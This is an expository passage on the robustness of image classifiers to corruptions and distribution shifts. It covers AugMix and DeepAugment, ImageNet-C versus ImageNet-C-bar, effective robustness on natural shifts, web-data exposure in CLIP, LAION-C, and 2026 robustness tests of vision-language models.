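Here $c_i(x)$ is the output of chain $i$. The weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are random shares that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The number $m$ is between 0 and 1 and is drawn from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, every division into three shares is equally likely, and so is every value of $m$. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the final picture is 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% from the three chains.

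Blending short chains of operations with the original picture adds variety while keeping the object visible. A long chain also adds variety, but it can soon make the picture unrecognisable, and then its label is no longer right.

### The penalty for disagreement

AugMix also changes what the network learns from these pictures. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, and the network predicts a probability for every class for the original and for both copies. The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

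$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, and only the original photograph enters it. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. To compute it, average the three predictions to get $M$, and then average their distances from $M$:

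$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

Suppose a network choosing between cat and dog predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original image and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) for the two copies. The mean prediction is (0.6, 0.4). The first prediction's distance from the mean is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226. The second distance is zero because that prediction equals the mean, and the third is about 0.184. The divergence is the average of the three distances, about 0.137 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if all three predictions were the same.

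This penalty would be zero if the network gave the same answer to every picture, but the first term would then be large. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with one altered copy worked less well than comparing it with two, and that a third copy added little.

### What AugMix achieved

The table gives ResNet-50 results from the AugMix paper. Lower is better in every column.

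| Training | Clean error | mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Patches of uniform noise | 24.5% | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 22.8% | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Random choice of the same operations | 23.6% | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 27.2% | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 25.2% | 64.9 | 38.9 |

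AugMix improved all three scores, which is unusual because methods that help with corrupted images often reduce accuracy on clean ones. It lowered the Corruption Error for all 15 corruptions. The error fell most for contrast (from 79 to 58), then motion blur (84 to 66), and least for brightness (65 to 58).

The improvement in mFR may come partly from overlap between AugMix's training operations and the test. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but they kept rotation and sideways shifts, which are two of the ten perturbations in ImageNet-P. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the flip rate for motion blur fell by about half, from 62 to 30, and AugMix contains no blur operation.

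Stylised images lower the mCE by 7.3 points on their own, and adding them to AugMix brings it down to 64.9. (The AugMix paper's text gives 64.1, but the 15 Corruption Errors in its table average 64.9.) However, adding stylised images also raises the clean error to 25.2%, higher than with standard training, and slightly worsens the mFR. The Corruption Error for zoom blur rises from 66 with AugMix alone to 72.

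Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C with small images in ten classes, to test which part of AugMix matters most. A Wide ResNet with standard training misclassified 26.9% of the images.

| Training | Without disagreement penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random operations, no blending | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Random operations, blended | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Variety clearly contributes most on the small images of CIFAR-10-C, where random operations account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. Blending adds roughly 3.5 to 4 points and the penalty about 2, and each helps nearly as much with the other as without it. Variety seems to matter less on ImageNet, where random operations alone lowered the mCE by only 4.5 points, compared with 12.2 for AugMix, and did worse than AutoAugment's tuned combinations. On CIFAR-10-C they did better than AutoAugment, with an error rate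 of 17.0% against 23.9%.

AugMix also made networks better calibrated. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.0 percentage points to 8.5, averaged over four networks.

### How DeepAugment distorts images

AugMix can produce only mixtures of the operations on its list. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, distorts pictures by passing them through two damaged neural networks. One, EDSR, enlarges pictures and fills in detail, and the other, CAE, compresses pictures and restores them. When undamaged, both networks produce a picture that looks much like the input.

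DeepAugment passes pictures through neural networks while changing the networks' weights and activations. The weights are the numbers a network has learned, and DeepAugment may set some to zero, reverse their signs or flip them around. The activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes a picture. The resulting picture still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears and textures that would be hard to produce with a list of ordinary operations. Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the changes carefully, and they even made a version with untrained networks whose weights are random.

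DeepAugment runs the whole ImageNet training set through both damaged networks and trains ResNet-50 on the two distorted copies together with the clean photographs. This lowered mCE from the paper's baseline of 76.7 to 60.4. Using both networks worked better than using EDSR alone (64.0) or CAE alone (67.0). Clean error fell slightly, from 23.9% to 23.3%.

About 40% of DeepAugment's gain comes from the three noise corruptions, which are a fifth of the test. It does little for zoom blur, where the Corruption Error only falls from 80 to 76. AugMix reaches 64 on zoom blur but helps much less with noise. The two therefore work well together, lowering the mCE to 53.6 with a clean error of 24.2%.

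The larger ResNeXt-101 scored 44.5 with AugMix and DeepAugment combined. The same network scored 51.7 after training on about a billion Instagram pictures, though that version had a lower error on clean photographs, 17.8% compared with 20.1%.

### Whether the training resembles the test

Neither method trains on ImageNet-C's corruptions directly. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, object that leaving them out isn't enough, because a permitted operation can produce nearly the same picture as a forbidden one. For example, overlaying copies of a picture shifted sideways by different amounts produces something that looks like motion blur. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with overlaid alterations of one type at a time, geometric alterations improved results on motion blur a great deal, while colour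 alterations didn't improve them at all. AugMix also overlays shifted copies, which may be why motion blur is one of its best results.

To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure how similar two alterations are. They took an ordinary classifier and read off $\hat f(x)$, the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for a picture $x$. An alteration $t$ changes these numbers, and its average effect is

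$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's alterations and $c$ runs over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration and ignores the rest, because a network needs to see something similar only now and then. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

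They trained networks with all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance predicted the error fairly well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 means the two orderings match exactly). The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.27 for brightness. Training only on the AugMix alterations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one point over ordinary AugMix, while training only on the most distant ones reduced it by about five points.

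If resemblance matters this much, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and the distortion of light through rippling water. They called the result ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") and chose severity levels that would make it about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. They fixed this procedure before looking at any method's results. The table gives plain error rates, not mCE, and each gain is the improvement over standard training.

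| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

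Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a square part of each picture, is level with AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions it keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps about 60%. DeepAugment, with or without AugMix, keeps somewhat more than half. (The DeepAugment networks came from the original paper and had different training settings, so their gains are less exact.)

ImageNet-C̄ does not seem to be harder than ImageNet-C in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on data augmentation. Three of them did better on ImageNet-C̄, and the other two were at most about a point worse.

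But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because stylised photographs lost two thirds of their benefit even though they look nothing like any ImageNet-C corruption. The results also depend a good deal on which new corruptions are chosen. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be no better than standard training, though AugMix would still be about three points ahead.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports the more optimistic finding that well-tuned training on Gaussian and speckle noise generalises surprisingly well to unseen corruptions. The paper's stronger method trains against the noise that causes the most errors. In Mintun and colleagues' comparison, this method gained 9.3 points on ImageNet-C and 3.8 on ImageNet-C̄, so less than half of the gain carried over.

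The objection is therefore right that ImageNet-C exaggerates the gains from every augmentation method in the comparison, but AugMix and DeepAugment still help with corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Researchers can't detect the exaggeration with ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions, because these closely resemble the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and testing on another that looks different.

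### Training methods in 2026

Some recent methods change the network itself and can be combined with augmentation. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that a network's early layers respond more steadily to corrupted pictures than its later ones. Early in training, their method compares the first layers' output on clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures and selects filters (small pattern detectors) whose output changes little. It keeps the steadier half and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of that half. These filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network continues to learn. The extra work takes about a third of a second in a 38-minute epoch (one pass through the training data).

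The next table gives their ResNet-50 results. The mCE on ImageNet-C̄ also uses AlexNet as the baseline.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Standard, with the new method | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix, with the new method | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
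| Modern recipe, with the new method | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 |

The pattern Mintun and colleagues found appears again. The new method lowers the mCE on ImageNet-C by four or five points each time, but on ImageNet-C̄ it improves the score by about one point at best and makes it slightly worse when combined with AugMix. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than a point, a trade-off Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

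Part of the difference may come from how the method selects its filters. It makes its corrupted pictures by changing the contrast and adding noise, and ImageNet-C tests both. Yang and colleagues also tried other alterations on the smaller ResNet-18. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 32.9% without the method, 34.9% with contrast and noise, 34.8% with smooth, low-frequency disturbances and 33.8% with solarising. So the method can work without direct overlap, although the differences are small and eight runs with different random seeds ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%.

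AugMix gains 3.9 points in Yang and colleagues' tests, compared with 12.2 in its original paper. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs and Hendrycks and colleagues for 180, which probably explains some of the gap.

The modern recipe helps more than either AugMix or DeepAugment. It combines several kinds of augmentation with 600 epochs of training. It lowers the mCE by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C̄, and raises clean accuracy by five points. The gain is larger on the unfamiliar corruptions in ImageNet-C̄, so it is unlikely to come mainly from the augmentations resembling those in ImageNet-C.

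*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports gains of a similar size from other changes to training. Its best ResNet-50 classifies 43.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, or 46.5% with strong augmentation, which is 7.3 points above the baseline. DeepAugment and AugMix together had already raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19 points in 2021. They also lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, while Yang and colleagues reached 61.5 from the same baseline, so the older combination still outperforms both new methods on this network.

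## Whether a better benchmark score means greater robustness

AugMix and DeepAugment help classifiers cope with simulated damage, but people who use a classifier care more about how it handles the variety of ordinary pictures. In 2020, two research groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether gains on simulated damage carry over to real images.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, as in ImageNet-C, and natural if the images are unaltered. Their natural tests include ImageNet-A, video frames, and ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers had helped to collect the new photographs in ImageNetV2 by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's own test set.

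Like relative mCE, their main measure separates robustness from accuracy in general, but it compares a classifier with many others and not with AlexNet alone. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard classifiers and fitted a curve $\beta$, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new set from a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Effective robustness is what a classifier achieves beyond that:

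$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary photographs and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new set. If standard classifiers with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 64% on the new set (invented figures), a classifier that gets 76% on ImageNet and 67% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it makes classifiers less accurate on the new images. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the plain change in accuracy on the new set, which they call relative robustness, and say that both measures should be positive.

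Effective robustness on corrupted images correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied image collections was the only method that helped on several natural tests, and it helped only a little. For one network, training with 300 million extra images narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another network trained on the same images showed no benefit.

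The low correlation is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than it looks. Standard classifiers lie almost exactly on the curve for ImageNetV2, and few others are far from it, so there is little effective robustness to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, and it's hard to see why learning to cope with noise would help a classifier recognize them.

### Renditions and real blur

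Hendrycks and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with natural tests on which augmentation does help. These included ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and Real Blurry Images. For the latter, they collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for a class name plus the word "blurry". The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50, except in the last row. Simulated blur is the average over ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions.

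| Training | Photographs, same 200 classes as ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
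| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while the error on photographs stayed the same, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 11.2 points for the combination on ImageNet-R. The claim that synthetic gains never carry over is therefore false.

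Every method that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, and combining AugMix with DeepAugment worked best on both. But the combination lowered the error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur and only 7 on real blur. ImageNet-C seems to rank the methods about right but overstate how much they help. On the real photographs, a deeper network with standard training did as well as AugMix or DeepAugment alone.

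### Where augmentation does little

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported tests on which their methods failed. For StreetView StoreFronts, they trained networks to sort pictures of shops and other businesses into 20 types, using 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed one thing. An older camera or an earlier year raised ResNet-50's error only slightly, from 27.2% to at most 28.6%, but pictures from France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix brought that down to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts look different as buildings, and blending or smearing pictures of North American ones doesn't show a network what French ones look like.

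DeepFashion Remixed tests clothing recognition when the garment is larger, smaller, partly hidden, or seen from another angle. The score is mean average precision, which suits pictures with several correct labels, and higher is better. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under familiar conditions and 55.1 on average under the changed ones. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, leaving the gap between them about the same.

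On ImageNet-A, AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 3.8%, and adding DeepAugment brought it to 3.9%. Pretraining on ten times more labelled images, which had barely helped with renditions, raised it to 11.4%. The way ImageNet-A was built lowers any ResNet-50's score, but augmentation also did little for the larger ResNeXt-101, raising its accuracy from 10.2% to 11.5%.

A later test supports the same conclusion. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept pictures that four chosen models all got wrong, and 4,835 remained after people checked the labels. In their tests, DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 81.7 to 70.3, but the model's accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. With AugMix,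 its accuracy on ImageNet-D was 8.8%.

One of the four models used for selection was a ResNet-50, so these scores are all close to the lowest possible and a difference of one point means little. The low scores also don't show that such pictures are hard in general, since one version of CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, got about 94% or more of the generated pictures right before the selection. Still, the comparison shows that a model can improve greatly on ImageNet-C with no visible gain on strange backgrounds and materials.

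Augmentation helps when the change affects texture and fine detail, as when an image is blurred or rendered as a painting, but it helps much less when the object itself, its position or its surroundings are unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree and conclude that no method they tried improved robustness consistently.

### What the training images contain

The largest gain on ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness* came from pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures, which cut ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Unlike ImageNet, Instagram has many paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues could not examine the training images, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network.

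However, exposure to renditions can't explain all of the network's improvement from pretraining on Instagram images. That pretraining also raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, from 10.2% to 45.4%.

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers have to remove images from the training data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this with CLIP and LAION, an open collection of web images with captions. They scored the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model computes for them. For each test picture $t$, they removed every training picture $x$ with

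$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x').$$

Researchers started with about 200 million web pictures and removed any that were more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 5.7 million pictures for ImageNet-R and 8.3 million for ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. When CLIP was trained on the rest, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R and from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would get about 14% of the drawings right. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's success.

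But the filter removed drawings of dogs that resembled the test drawings of dogs, and left drawings of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that the filtered collection still held at least 11 million renditions, and this time they tried to remove them all. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to recognise photographs and renditions, and kept only the images it classified with high confidence. They then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on several test sets, from which they had also removed misfiled pictures.

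| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The two studies are consistent. CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions if it hasn't trained on any, but it doesn't need to have trained on images very like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go a little too far in saying that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image, because an accuracy of 17.8% is still well above guessing, and networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The proportion of accuracy lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so the loss probably doesn't vanish at larger sizes, though nobody has run this experiment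 with billions.

Recent scores are hard to interpret for this reason. In August 2025, *DINOv3* reported an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, the best among the image encoders it compared. (An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, on which researchers train a simple classifier.) DINOv3 scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet-R, and came close behind PE, an encoder trained with captions, on ImageNet-A. Models trained on web images have very likely seen many cartoons, grainy photographs and badly compressed files.

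### LAION-C and its unusual distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the surprise with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
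- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels. They applied them to photographs from 16 broad categories, which gave about 131,000 test images, and tested 58 models.

The LAION-C paper offers three indirect measures of how unfamiliar its images are. A search of LAION easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models did worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of image features, was larger between LAION-C and LAION (about 70) than between ImageNet-C and LAION (about 40).

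The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are familiar. The other two measures are weaker evidence of novelty. Li and colleagues set the hardest level so that either people or a chosen model could only guess, so the test would be difficult whether or not its distortions were new. A very strong distortion of a familiar kind would also move the feature statistics. LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C, but nobody has counted how many mosaics and glitched pictures LAION contains.

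Nineteen people also took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had 2 seconds to choose a category, and earned a bonus for high scores. Each person saw two of the six distortions, so the row for the best people combines the top scores of different people. All figures are percent accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| | All | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
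|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| Best people | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L, large vision transformers pretrained on tens of millions of images, beat the best-performing people by a wide margin on the shapes and checkerboard distortions, but people still do better on Mosaic. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54.1%, about the same as the best-performing people.

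A low score could mean that a distortion has removed the information needed to classify the image. To check, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched. It also rose on shapes and stickers, though the paper gives conflicting starting figures for both. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify them correctly, and ordinary models have room to improve.

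Models and people don't fail on the same pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share to expect by chance. If a model and a person are each right 60% of the time, they will agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 66%, $\kappa$ is 0.14/0.48, or about 0.29. The measured values ran from about 0 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical patterns of error. Models may be using scraps of background that people ignore. At the hardest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still do better than people.

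The best web-trained models did not collapse on the unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C, so their ImageNet-C scores don't come only from having seen blur and compression before, and much of the progress since ResNet-50 is real. ImageNet-C alone could not have shown this, because a model that has learned from millions of blurry pictures can get the same score as one that copes with new kinds of damage. Its scores are still somewhat informative. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with LAION-C's, which means that the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

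### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and many of them handle ImageNet-C's noise and compression well. *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using 49 kinds of alteration in 133 settings. The nine models in the main comparison had largest drops in accuracy of 26 to 34 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The most harmful alterations were strong upsampling, which resizes a picture by interpolating pixels, and elastic stretching, also one of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

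How bad an altered picture looked to people was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. A strong change in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, mild glass blur by 8.1, and turning the picture upside down by 10.3. Mild glass blur lowered scores more than strong glass blur did, which suggests that the severity settings need checking. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, who built the test, suspect that these models depend on the exact arrangement of small patches, which stretching and resampling disturb but a change in brightness does not.

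Smaller experiments add little so far. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model on blurred versions of 100 pictures that both had handled correctly. Each model's accuracy fell by 3 points, but a sample of 100 is too small to tell whether the larger model copes better.

A small drop in score on altered pictures can also mean that a model was hardly using the pictures. When *VLM-RobustBench* removed the picture entirely, the nine models' scores fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from academic subjects. On MMMU-Pro, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did slightly better on average with altered pictures than with the originals.
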